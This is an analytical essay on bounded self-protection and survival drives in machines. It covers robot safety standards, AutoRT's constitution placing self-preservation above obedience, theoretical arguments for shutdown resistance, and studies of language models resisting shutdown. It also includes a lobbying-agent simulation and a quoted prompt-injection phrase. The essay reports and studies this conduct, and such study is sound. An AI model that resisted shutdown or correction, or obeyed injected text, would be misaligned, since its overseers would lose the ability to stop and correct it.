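ISO 25785-1, the safety standard for industrial mobile robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", was unfinished in 2026. It covers robots that have legs and robots that balance on wheels. According to the original proposal, which the British trade body MTA published, ISO had no safety standard for these robots, either in print or in preparation. By the middle of the year, ISO had sent out a committee draft for consultation, but national standards bodies still had to vote on a later draft. A parallel European project began on 9 January, according to the German standards institute DIN.

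Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It will cover the robots, and a second part will cover their installation. The Robot Report says a study group at the engineering association IEEE wants standards that also cover how to measure stability and how a robot should respond to a fall. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather attributes the gap to existing standards having been written for static, isolated machines.

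China has moved faster, though with a different purpose. Its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of their drafters. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, half the speed a robot must be able to reach on flat ground. They also require the robot to update its joint and posture measurements at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 3 cm in 20 milliseconds. Most of the figures in the interview concern whether a robot can do useful work, such as grasping rigid objects successfully 90% of the time, and the drafter describes them as minimum performance requirements.

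Companies may not wait for the international standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months. He cites Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who argues that a robot that has to rely on collision avoidance has already made a mistake earlier in its decisions. Cass puts humanoids about ten years behind self-driving cars in learning from such mistakes. His company sells data services to robot makers, so he has a financial interest in this view, but a home with children, pets and clutter is clearly harder to plan for than a fenced factory cell. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, including falls, and fewer with standards.

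### A constitution that put the robot before its orders

The protections described so far are numerical limits and circuits. In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described robots that also had a self-protection rule written in English. Their system, AutoRT, used a language model to generate tasks for a fleet of office robots, each with one arm on a wheeled base. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 robots attempted tasks 77,000 times over seven months in four buildings, to collect varied data for training other robots.

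The language model received a list of rules that the team called a robot constitution. Some were practical: the robot should not handle sharp objects, electrical equipment or living things, lift anything heavier than a book, or try a job that needs two arms. Above these were three rules adapted from Asimov's laws, in a different order:

| Rank | Asimov's laws | AutoRT's constitution |
|---|---|---|
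| 1 | Do not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm | Do not injure a human |
| 2 | Obey human orders | Protect the robot's own existence |
| 3 | Protect the robot's own existence | Obey human orders |

The AutoRT team deliberately moved self-preservation above obedience. They explain that their robots were "currently more in need of protection from humans" than humans were from the robots, because people might ask for something that would damage a robot. They also dropped the clause about inaction, because the robots could do little to help anyone and the team did not want to bias them towards doing nothing.

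The second rule had a small role in practice, although out of context it looks like what people fear, an instruction for a machine to put its own survival before its orders. The language model used the constitution when it proposed tasks, such as moving an orange or closing a drawer, and again when it filtered them. Some worked examples in the filter's prompt rejected tasks because they were too heavy, needed two arms or could harm a person, but none cited the self-protection rule. The practical rules probably did more to protect the robots from damage.

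The rule also did not affect how a robot could be stopped. Every robot paused if the force on its joints passed a limit, and anyone could disengage a robot at once with a physical emergency stop button. Unless the team had barricaded the work area, at least one person had to keep all the robots in sight. A supervisor typically watched three to five robots. People also removed dangerous objects beforehand, even though the constitution told the model to avoid them.

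The team had good reason not to rely on the written rules. They checked 259 tasks that the model had proposed and judged 31 unsuitable. The filter caught 17 of the 31, or 55%, and also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all for robots that people were controlling remotely, and the operators turned them down.

The constitution did help in a harder test. The team set up five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and prompted the model to suggest dangerous tasks. A filter rejected 4 of 36 unsuitable tasks without the constitution and 34 with it. Two dangerous tasks still passed, and Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow the rules in its prompt.

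Their ranking makes sense for a research robot in an office, where refusing an order means one missed attempt at picking up a sponge. It would be wrong for a robot that carries people out of burning buildings, for much the same reason that electrical codes let a fire pump burn out rather than shut down. The team chose the ranking to suit the robots' work and could change it by editing a line of text.

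### After AutoRT

Software wrote most of the same company's next constitutions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, March 2025) describes how the team used AI models to generate dangerous versions of ordinary scenes, such as a chainsaw on a dining table, and to write rules to prevent the harm. Another process searched for situations in which a rule would give a bad result, then amended the rule. To test the rules, the team built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a set of questions based partly on hospital injury reports, and measured how often a model's judgments about which actions were undesirable matched people's.

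They compared 339 constitutions, in normal conditions and with a prompt that told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad:

| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal conditions, the best constitution added only about four percentage points. Constitutions helped more when the model's own judgement was unreliable, because a specific rule such as "stay inside the fence" requires little judgement. The comparison somewhat favors the constitutions, since the model without one had to answer a vaguer question. The best constitution was also about 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check.

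Checking the generated constitution matters because, under one of its rules, the robot must put safety first unless it can achieve "a greater good for humanity or for my own existence" by accepting more risk. This rule lists the robot's existence alongside humanity's good as a reason to take a risk, whereas AutoRT's constitution put the robot's existence below human safety. Another rule in the generated constitution does put human safety above everything else. In a test with a self-driving car, the generated constitution caught all seven dangerous commands, such as driving into a pedestrian, but none of them would have revealed the problem because none offered the car a way to save itself at someone's expense.

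Sermanet and colleagues intended the constitutions for research only and say that people should review any constitution before a robot uses it. They also propose a separate "safety brain", a guarded module that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body. They tested the checking step but did not build the whole system.

Google DeepMind's later work focuses more on recognizing danger and asking for help. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, extended the benchmark to test whether models recognize, for example, that a box may be too heavy to lift. On 30 July 2026 the company announced Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a companion model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the work and can stop the robot safely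 if someone comes too close. The robot resumes only when the area is clear, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A new benchmark tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

This stop resembles separation monitoring, but a model that recognises people in camera images triggers it. The model might notice a child behind a sofa whom a scanner at ankle height would miss, but it might also fail in ways that nobody can calculate from speed and braking time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory that used it would still need the scanner, the torque limits and the emergency stop button.

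## What separates bounded self-protection from a survival drive

A robot arm that stops when someone comes too close, a laptop that shuts down when it overheats and a probe that drops into safe mode all protect something by doing less. People who worry about survival drives in AI instead expect a system that protects itself by staying on, even when its operators want it off. They think a capable system could arrive at this behaviour while working out how to reach some other goal, without anyone having to program it.

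### Why most goals favour staying on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 and restated it with a chess example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He argues that if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while it is off, then it should try to keep people from turning it off.

Bostrom (2012) generalizes the argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often do more for that goal later if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep existing even if it doesn't value survival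 for its own sake.

As an inequality, an agent that cares only about reaching its goals has a reason to resist shutdown when:

*q × (V_on − V_off) > c*

Here *q* is how much resisting would lower the probability of shutdown. *V_on* and *V_off* measure how well the agent expects its goals to turn out if it stays on or goes off, and *c* is what the agent gives up by resisting. For the chess robot, *V_off* is zero, so it has a reason to take any precaution that works and has a small *c*. For an agent whose only goal is to be off by midnight, *V_off* is larger than *V_on*, so it has no reason to resist.

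Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an agent may have little reason to preserve one copy if another with the same goals will carry on. Later discussions often leave this out. Such an agent might let operators delete a copy but would resist attempts to change its goals.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", which Omohundro used for tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The word suggests a feeling, like hunger. Bostrom points out that most people fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. The same caution applies to "survival drive", which describes what a system does and implies nothing about what it feels.

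### Thorstad's objection

The argument moves from "staying on would help with this goal" to "the agent will probably try to stay on". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this step needs further assumptions, because an agent may have many goals. Working through the night would help an employee finish a report, but the employee may not do it, because people also want to sleep and see their families. An AI agent might likewise have goals that count against staying on, such as respecting what people want. To predict its behaviour, one has to know all its goals and how it weighs them against each other.

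Thorstad is mainly concerned with arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. These arguments work only if the agent would resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would lead to catastrophe. That is harder to establish, because a catastrophe would prevent an agent from achieving many of the goals it might have.

Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about calculating digits of pi. But this shows only that such an agent is possible, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's question of how likely developers are to produce one.

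In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires are selected at random, because we lack information about its goals. Even so, decision theory implies that the agent will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, which supports part of Bostrom's list. But developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, so these biases could be stronger or weaker in practice.

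Others have tried to prove that shutdown is a problem. Elliott Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. From six assumptions about the agent's preferences, Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what would happen after that.

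Thorstad replies that this describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A request is evidence, since the people making it may know of a danger that the agent has missed. Suppose that staying on is worth 10 points to the agent and being off is worth nothing. After an urgent request, it concludes that there is a 20% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000 points. Staying on is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −192 points. With invented probabilities of shutdown, which stay the same throughout for simplicity, the choices compare like this:

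| The agent's choice | Probability of shutdown | Expected points before the request | Expected points after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent pressing | 5% | 9.5 | −182.4 |
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 7.0 | −134.4 |
| Press the button | 90% | 1.0 | −19.2 |

The agent does best by protecting itself until the request arrives, and then by pressing its own off button. Its best choice changes only because it counts the disaster as a loss. If it cared about nothing but games of chess, it would learn from the request only that somebody was about to turn it off, and preventing that would still be its best choice.

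An agent might also comply just because someone asked it to. Thorstad's dog will drop something when told to, even though it would rather eat it. Thornley assumes that the agent does not care whether anyone has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. An agent that cared about respecting people's wishes would violate that assumption, because it would consider ignoring a request bad in itself.

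Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar instead consider what an agent learns in training. They assume that training determines an agent's rewards only in situations it has met, and that every set of rewards that fits the training is equally likely. If a set favours shutting down in some new situation, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces a set that favours staying on, provided the agent is patient. A situation can offer many such states, so most sets would favour staying on.

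Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal will not steal an unguarded albino snake just because they have never seen one. Current AI models also generalise what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. An agent that had learned to honour shutdown requests would probably honour many kinds of request it had never seen.

These replies show that the argument for a survival drive is incomplete, but they don't show that it is false. They are strongest against the claim about catastrophe. A system that stays on can cause trouble well short of that, as Intelsat found when it could not silence Galaxy 15, and an agent with one task and few other goals has a reason to stay on even without elaborate assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the claim at about the right strength. Continued operation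 can become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but it does not follow that every capable AI must resist intervention.

### A limit and a maximum

A designer might give a computer the rule "keep the temperature below 85 °C". At 70 °C the computer already complies, and a second fan would not make it comply any better. At 86 °C it has to act, but it can stop once the temperature is back at 84 °C.

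The rule "maximise the chance of still running a year from now" has no such stopping point. Suppose the computer faces four independent risks over the year: a 1% chance of fatal overheating, a 2% chance of a lasting power failure, a 1% chance that its hardware breaks, and a 5% chance that its operators switch it off for good. Its chance of still running is:

*P = (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 91.2%*

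If each precaution removes nine-tenths of one risk, the chance rises like this:

| Precaution | Risk before | Risk after | Chance of still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 91.2% |
| Better cooling | 1% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Backup power | 2% | 0.2% | 93.8% |
| Spare hardware | 1% | 0.1% | 94.6% |
| Hindering the operators | 5% | 0.5% | 99.1% |

The formula counts the operators as a risk, just like heat and power cuts. They happen to be the largest risk, so a system that took the most valuable precaution first would start by guarding against them. Even after all four precautions, halving any remaining risk would raise the chance again, so the system would always have a reason to take another.

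Replacing the maximum with a target does not reliably solve this. A system told to reach a 94% chance of still running could stop after adding the spare hardware. But the chance that the operators will switch it off limits that figure to 95%, however much cooling, power or hardware it adds, so a system told to reach 96% could succeed only by making them less likely to do so. A limit is therefore safe only if the quantity it applies to does not count an authorised shutdown as a failure.

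A modest goal can also lead to open-ended effort if a system tries to maximize its chance of achieving it. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips, which always takes the action with the highest expected success. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the last, but if checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about and no other action does more for the goal, the agent will keep checking and gathering resources to check with.

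The temperature rule could go wrong in the same way. A system that maximised the probability of never exceeding 85 °C would also have a reason to keep adding fans. Its best precaution would probably be to turn itself off, since a computer that is off produces no heat, and it would then have a reason to stop anyone from turning it back on.

An ordinary laptop has no such tendency, partly because its protection rule is modestly worded. The other reason is how the protection works. It compares a reading with a limit and starts a response that engineers chose. It does not estimate the probability of success or search for ways to raise it.

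### The cases side by side

This contrast suggests six tests for a machine's self-protection. Engineers should have fixed its triggers and its responses in advance, and those responses should make the machine do less. People should be able to override it. The machine should not respond to its off switch as it would to a threat, and it should not acquire resources to make itself safer.

| Case | Fixed triggers | Fixed responses | Does less | People can override | Off switch is not a threat | Acquires no resources |
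|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Horizons' safe mode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NEAR after its aborted burn | Yes | Yes | **No** | **Not in time** | Yes | Yes |
| Spirit's restarts | Yes | Yes | **No** | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Gaia's reboots | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | **Partly fails** | Yes |
| Galaxy 15 in 2010 | Yes | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| A processor's cut-off at about 125 °C | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
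| Power plants' trips in Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Not in time** | Yes | Yes |
| A factory robot's protective stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system that maximises its chance of running | **No** | **No** | **No** | **Not reliably** | **No** | **No** |

All the real machines pass the tests for fixed triggers, fixed responses and resources. They fail mostly in the other columns, and several of those failures did serious harm. NEAR burned 29 kg of fuel while trying to steady itself, and Spirit's restarts kept it awake until its batteries ran down. Doing less is a good sign in a protective response, but a spacecraft sometimes has to act to protect itself, such as by turning towards the Sun.

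For months, Intelsat could not silence Galaxy 15 because the satellite's command unit had stopped working and it could not respond to any command. A satellite with a survival drive might have looked the same from the ground, so it is risky to judge a machine by its effects alone. Whether people can override a machine depends on working hardware as well as on the machine's rules.

Gaia is the only real machine in the table with a mark against it for its off switch, because it could have restarted after a deliberate power cut just as it would after an accidental one. But it did nothing beforehand to make a power cut less likely, whereas a system with a survival drive would try to avoid being turned off as well as recover from it. To do that, it would need some way of predicting what its operators were about to do.

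The processor's cut-off does not strictly meet the definition of bounded self-protection, because nobody can disable it. This matters little, since the cut-off only turns the computer off, and a person who wants it off can hold down the power button. An override is more important when self-protection keeps a machine running.

The tests apply to one machine at a time, so they miss the danger of a cascade like the one in Spain, where each plant passed most of the tests. Some of the plants' limits were also set wrongly. When a limit is fixed in advance, anyone who checks the settings can predict what the machine will do, even if the limit is wrong.

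### A difference of kind or of ability

The hypothetical system in the last row may differ in kind from the real machines, or it may only be more capable. The distinction matters because engineers keep making machines more capable, and if capability is the only difference, every improvement in fault protection is a small step towards a survival drive.

*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) offers some support for this view. Its scale runs from 0 to 5, with safe mode at the bottom. At Level 0, the spacecraft's only autonomous action is switching to safe mode when it detects an anomaly or an out-of-bounds value. At Level 2, it predicts risks and plans responses, but people on the ground have to start any action. At Level 3, it carries out those plans without human approval, and at Level 5 it sets its own missions while people check on it occasionally. Baker and Phillips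 regard the levels as points on a continuous scale.

They also count survival among the four main purposes of every autonomous system, arguing that a system can't achieve its goals if it stops operating. Omohundro makes the same argument as a warning, but here engineers present it as a design aim. They do allow a system to sacrifice a part to save the whole, as when a fuse blows to protect a circuit.

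*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) argues that how hard it is to keep an off switch working depends on what the machine can affect. It is easy with a self-driving car, because the designers can include an emergency switch and make sure that nothing the car controls can damage the switch or stop a person from using it. It becomes hard when an agent can create or take control of new actuators, the parts through which it acts on the world. Holtman thinks an internet connection is enough to give a sufficiently advanced agent this ability.

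AutoRT's office robots are an easy case because their self-protection rule had no influence over the emergency stop button. The rule put a robot's existence above obeying people, and taken alone it was almost as open-ended as a survival drive.

Holtman also simulated an agent with a fixed goal and varying power. It runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent does nothing to influence the public, they press the button at the end of the sixth step. In any step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later press.

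| Delay from each act of lobbying | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| None | Builds petrol cars for six steps, then switches to electric cars |
| 0.1 steps | Lobbies once, and the public presses the button one step later |
| 1.5 steps or more | Lobbies repeatedly, and the public never presses the button |

Lobbying once means building one fewer petrol car, which loses the agent 2 points, but building petrol cars instead of electric ones for an extra step gains it 10. If later points count as much as earlier ones, its total rises from 310 to 318. Holtman's button changes what the factory makes and does not turn the agent off, but the agent would have the same kind of reason to delay a shutdown that reduced its total.

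The agent with no lobbying power looks perfectly obedient. It builds petrol cars until the public presses the button, then switches to electric cars without resistance. But it has the same goal in every run, so it obeys only because it lacks the means to resist. On this evidence, the difference between bounded self-protection and a survival drive seems to be one of ability.

But the simulation also supports the opposite view. Even with no lobbying power, the agent chose its actions by comparing the points each would lead to, and the button reduced its points. The incentive to interfere already existed, and lobbying power gave the agent a way to act on it. A laptop's thermal protection has no such incentive. If somebody connected it to a robot arm and the internet, it would still compare a temperature with a limit and turn the computer off if the limit was exceeded. A faster circuit or a more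 accurate sensor would not change this.

Bounded self-protection and a survival drive are therefore better understood as different in kind. The difference depends on whether a system chooses its actions by predicting their consequences, and whether it rates an action lower if the action would lead to it being switched off. The abilities of a system that does both determine how much harm it can do and how easily people can detect the problem, so good behaviour from a system with few abilities is weak evidence of how it would behave with more. For the thermal circuit, by contrast, engineers can read the whole list of responses.

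Engineers could still cross the line from bounded self-protection to a survival drive without intending to. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that rigid, pre-programmed behaviour will be inadequate for many future missions, and lists fault detection and recovery among the jobs for AI in orbit. Suppose engineers replaced Gaia's fixed responses with a program trained in simulation, where it earned a point for every hour the spacecraft had power and was in contact with Earth. Their purpose would be the same, and the program might well find recoveries no engineer had thought of.

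However, the program would no longer pass the test for fixed responses. If the simulations never included a deliberate retirement, every shutdown in its training would have been an accident that lowered its score. Gaia's operators could retire the real spacecraft because they could read its protections and work through them in order. They would have had to experiment with the trained program to find out what it did when someone tried to end the mission.

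### When training turns a means into an end

In the chess argument, staying on is useful because it leads to more chess. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes how training could make staying on rewarding in itself.

Developers often train AI systems by having people compare two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. Software then infers a reward for each situation from their picks. But people tend to favour behaviour that is likely to lead to a good result, even if it has achieved nothing yet, so the software may reward a promising step as if it were the result.

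Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much damage a small error can do. An agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate step, reaches the goal and then returns to the common state. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the wait averages 100 turns, the intermediate step subtracts 1 point and the goal adds 100. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns 99 points every 102 turns, or about 0.97 per turn.

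Now suppose the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate step 5 points, a twentieth of the value of the goal. Going round then earns 105 points every 102 turns, or about 1.03 a turn, but staying at the intermediate step earns 5 a turn. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay there forever. Under the true reward it loses a point every turn, which is the worst possible result.

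Something similar happened in an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward inferred in this way. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. Reaching the top rung was a promising step, so the learned reward gave points for it, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

The same mistake could affect shutdown, even if shutdown is what people want. They would favour behaviour that brought the agent closer to turning off, so the learned reward might give it points for each step in that direction. Since the agent could collect no more points once it was off, it would have a reason to keep approaching shutdown without getting there.

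Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the three-state model, and they argue for the shutdown case without an experiment. Their argument is still relevant to Thorstad's claim that an agent's other goals may outweigh its reasons for staying on, because those goals also come from training, and training can distort them. An agent could end up avoiding shutdown even though its developers had tried to teach it the opposite.

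### Evidence from AI models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Several leading models sometimes resisted a shutdown that would have left a task unfinished. Thorstad cites a reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which retested three leading models with clearer instructions and found that the resistance disappeared, even when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

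If these models had a strong drive to survive, a clearer instruction should not have been enough to remove it. A simpler explanation is that their instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and they gave too much weight to the task. However, the retest did not include Grok 4, the model in which Schlatter's team had found the effect hardest to remove.

The simpler explanation is only partly reassuring. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task is following the logic of the chess robot, though only until the task ends. Any other task that shutdown would interrupt could give it the same reason to resist. Clear instructions can outweigh that reason, but only if someone thinks to write them and the model prioritizes them.

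In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including self-preservation. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, how fully it covered the property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the laboratory.

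Only two of the studies dealt with self-preservation. Both found signs of it, and both received a "proceed with caution" rating on all three questions. Uuk and colleagues therefore call self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Stricter scoring lowers the rating to "speculative", and more generous scoring does not raise it.

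Both studies put models into artificial crises that threatened goals the models had been given. In one, harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem in front of it. In the other, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. The models might also have been playing a role that the scenario suggested.

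The review probably over-represents positive results, because the reviewers looked for influential work and striking findings attract more attention than null ones. But it covers models only up to mid-2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then. Uuk and colleagues caution that weak evidence from those models does not refute the theoretical argument, which may apply only to more capable systems.

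Neither study tested whether a model would acquire resources, hide its abilities or act well in advance to prevent a shutdown. These behaviours would best distinguish a survival drive from a clumsy attempt to finish a task, and no machine in the table showed them. Realistic tests may be hard to run, because a model with such a drive could do more harm the more closely the experiment resembled the real world.

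## Do AI agents need self-protection of their own?

Like a distant space probe, an AI agent copying a company's records overnight runs unattended, can lose hours of work to a fault, and may have to wait for help. Its designers therefore have ordinary reasons to protect it, whether or not it could ever develop a survival drive. They have to decide what to protect and how much of that protection should depend on the agent's own judgement.

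### What an agent may have to protect

Self-protection has been an ordinary goal for software since at least 2003, when Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM published *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They argued that computer systems were becoming too complicated for people to run. They proposed that administrators set the goals and the system handle the details, much as the nervous system controls a person's heartbeat. Self-protection was one of four abilities they wanted, along with self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-healing. A self-protecting system would defend itself against attacks and spreading failures, and use early warnings to prevent them.

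An agent that loses its working state, the record of what it has done and what remains, may have to start again or may repeat an action, such as paying an invoice. An agent also holds credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into other systems, and anyone who steals them can do whatever the agent could. A spending limit protects the owner from the agent's mistakes. An agent that responds to every failure by renting another server could run up a large bill overnight, much as Spirit's repeated restarts ran down its batteries.

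The agent's instructions need protection too, because a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. Someone can hide a sentence in a web page or a customer's comment, and the model may treat it as an instruction from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

An agent that controls a robot also has a body to protect. Fisher's *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* begins with a vacuum cleaner that returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. He points out that a robot with no self-protection would suffer avoidable damage from collisions, heat and electrical faults, and would never go for repairs.

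The money, passwords and work that an AI agent handles belong to its owner. Much of what looks like an agent protecting itself is therefore an agent protecting its owner's property, which it can do without valuing its own survival.

### A ten-hour migration

Suppose a company has an agent move 40 million customer records to a new database overnight. The agent copies them in 4,000 batches of 10,000, at nine seconds a batch, which takes ten hours. After each batch, it checks the copy and saves a checkpoint by writing the batch's number to a file on another machine. If the agent crashes, a replacement can read the number and continue from there, so the company loses at most nine seconds of copying.

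Three hours in, a monitor shows only 50 GB free on the new database's disk. The job is writing 100 GB an hour, so the disk will be full in half an hour. The agent takes three readings a minute apart, in case a large temporary file has caused a brief dip, and then pauses. Its designers let it delete its own temporary files, which it keeps in one folder. If that doesn't free enough space, it stays paused and messages the engineer on duty. Deleting last year's backups would free plenty of room, but the agent has no permission to do that, or to rent storage beyond its spending limit.

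Five hours in, a security scanner reports that the agent's database password has appeared in a public log. This time the agent should not wait for a second reading, because a thief may already be copying the records. It asks the company's credential service to cancel the password, which locks out both the agent and any thief. The agent resumes work when a person approves a new password with the same permissions. An agent that cared only about finishing on time might delay the cancellation, or first create a second account for itself, which it could also use to keep its access if its operators tried to lock it out.

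After seven hours and 2,800 batches, an authorised engineer orders the agent to stop. The company's lawyers may have found a problem with the new database, but the agent doesn't need to know the reason. It finishes or undoes the current batch, writes the checkpoint, gives up its password and stops. A supervisor program on another machine ends the process after 30 seconds, even if the agent hasn't finished these steps.

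The same supervisor restarts the agent after a crash, so the designers must make sure it doesn't also restart the agent after a stop order. Gaia's operators faced a similar problem when they retired the telescope, which could reboot after any loss of power. A simple solution for agents is to have the supervisor record stop orders where the agent cannot edit them, and check that record before every restart.

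An attacker could send a fake stop order. If the agent has saved a checkpoint, obeying a fake order delays the company's work, while ignoring a real one might do far more harm. The agent should therefore stop on fairly weak evidence that an order is real, but require strong evidence before it resumes or accepts new instructions. If a customer's comment field contains the words "stop orders no longer apply", the agent should copy them into the new database as data and not follow them as an instruction.

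The checkpoint also weakens the instrumental argument for resisting shutdown, because a replacement can resume from it and do the remaining 1,200 batches. Without it, stopping at seven hours would lose all the work done so far, so an agent whose only goal was a finished migration would have a strong reason to keep going. But the checkpoint removes that reason only if someone intends to resume the job. If the company has cancelled the migration, the agent could still reach its goal only by carrying on, so a supervisor that can end the process is still needed.

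### Fisher's formula and Harms's stories

Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, thinks that engineers can give AI a sense of self-preservation without endangering people. He proposes that an agent weigh its own condition against the effects of its actions on others:

*κ₁φ₁ + κ₂φ₂ + κ₃φ₃*

*φ₁* is the change in people's health, *φ₂* is the change in their well-being, including their property, and *φ₃* is the change in the condition of the agent's own mind. The *κ*s are weights that designers would choose. The agent may take any action that does not lower the total. Fisher calls the terms costs, but the rule makes sense only if higher numbers are better. Fisher decided against requiring every action to raise the total, because he thinks that would produce a society of "suffocating 'helpers'".

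An agent that followed this rule would avoid many accidents. The formula has no separate term for the agent's body, and Fisher considers the body much less valuable than the mind, but wrecking a robot also destroys somebody's property.

The rule deals less well with a stop order, because Fisher replaced Asimov's law of obedience with the term for well-being. Suppose that *κ₂* is 10 and *κ₃* is 5, and a company wants to delete an agent permanently. The deletion improves the company's well-being by 1 and damages the agent's mind by 10:

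*10 × 1 − 5 × 10 = −40*

If damage to the agent lowers the total of its weighted estimates, it may not cooperate. With a good backup, the damage would be close to zero and the agent could comply. Fisher asks why an AI would fear being off if it trusted people to start it again. But he allows that an AI might resist a human decision to turn AIs off, out of a sense of what is right. He also warns that any limits on self-preservation may have to be "soft", like the legal and social limits on people. The agent's self-protection is not bounded as a laptop's or a probe's is, because nobody can predict what the agent will do to protect itself without knowing every weight and estimate.

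Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, wants an agent whose only goal is to keep its human overseer able to correct its flaws and mistakes. He illustrates this with short stories about a robot called Cora and its owner, Prince. In one, a car speeds towards Cora as it crosses a street, and Cora hurries to the pavement because an injured robot would be harder for Prince to correct. In another, Prince orders Cora into a coma from which it may never wake. Cora knows that Prince may alter or destroy it in that state, but shuts down without protest because switching off a flawed machine is one of the best ways to correct it.

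Cora therefore avoids accidents and accepts shutdown for the same reason, which is simpler than balancing one goal against another. In the stories, when Prince orders a shutdown while Cora is painting his car, Cora asks whether to put the paint away first, much as the migration agent finishes its batch. If Prince dies without naming a successor, Cora leaves a note and shuts itself down.

In one of the less comfortable stories, Harry, a second person with authority over Cora, orders it into a coma so that he can alter its mind without Prince's knowledge. Cora shouts to wake Prince, asks Harry whether he is sure, and then obeys. When given a similar order to stop serving Prince altogether, it refuses. Cora will shut down even in what is probably a coup, but whether it lets people alter it depends on who is asking and who agrees.

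The goal is also open-ended. Harms accepts that an agent like Cora could always put spare time, money or computing power towards being slightly easier to correct. Cora usually holds back because it prefers cautious, reversible actions. For example, it refuses to steal or trade shares to make Prince rich enough to give it more attention. The agent has to learn that restraint too. If training taught it only to maximise people's ability to correct it, it might guard its overseer, and itself, far more zealously than anyone wanted. Harms presents the stories as a description of the behaviour he wants, and they are not evidence that anyone can train an agent to behave that way.

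### Agents that seek their own shutdown

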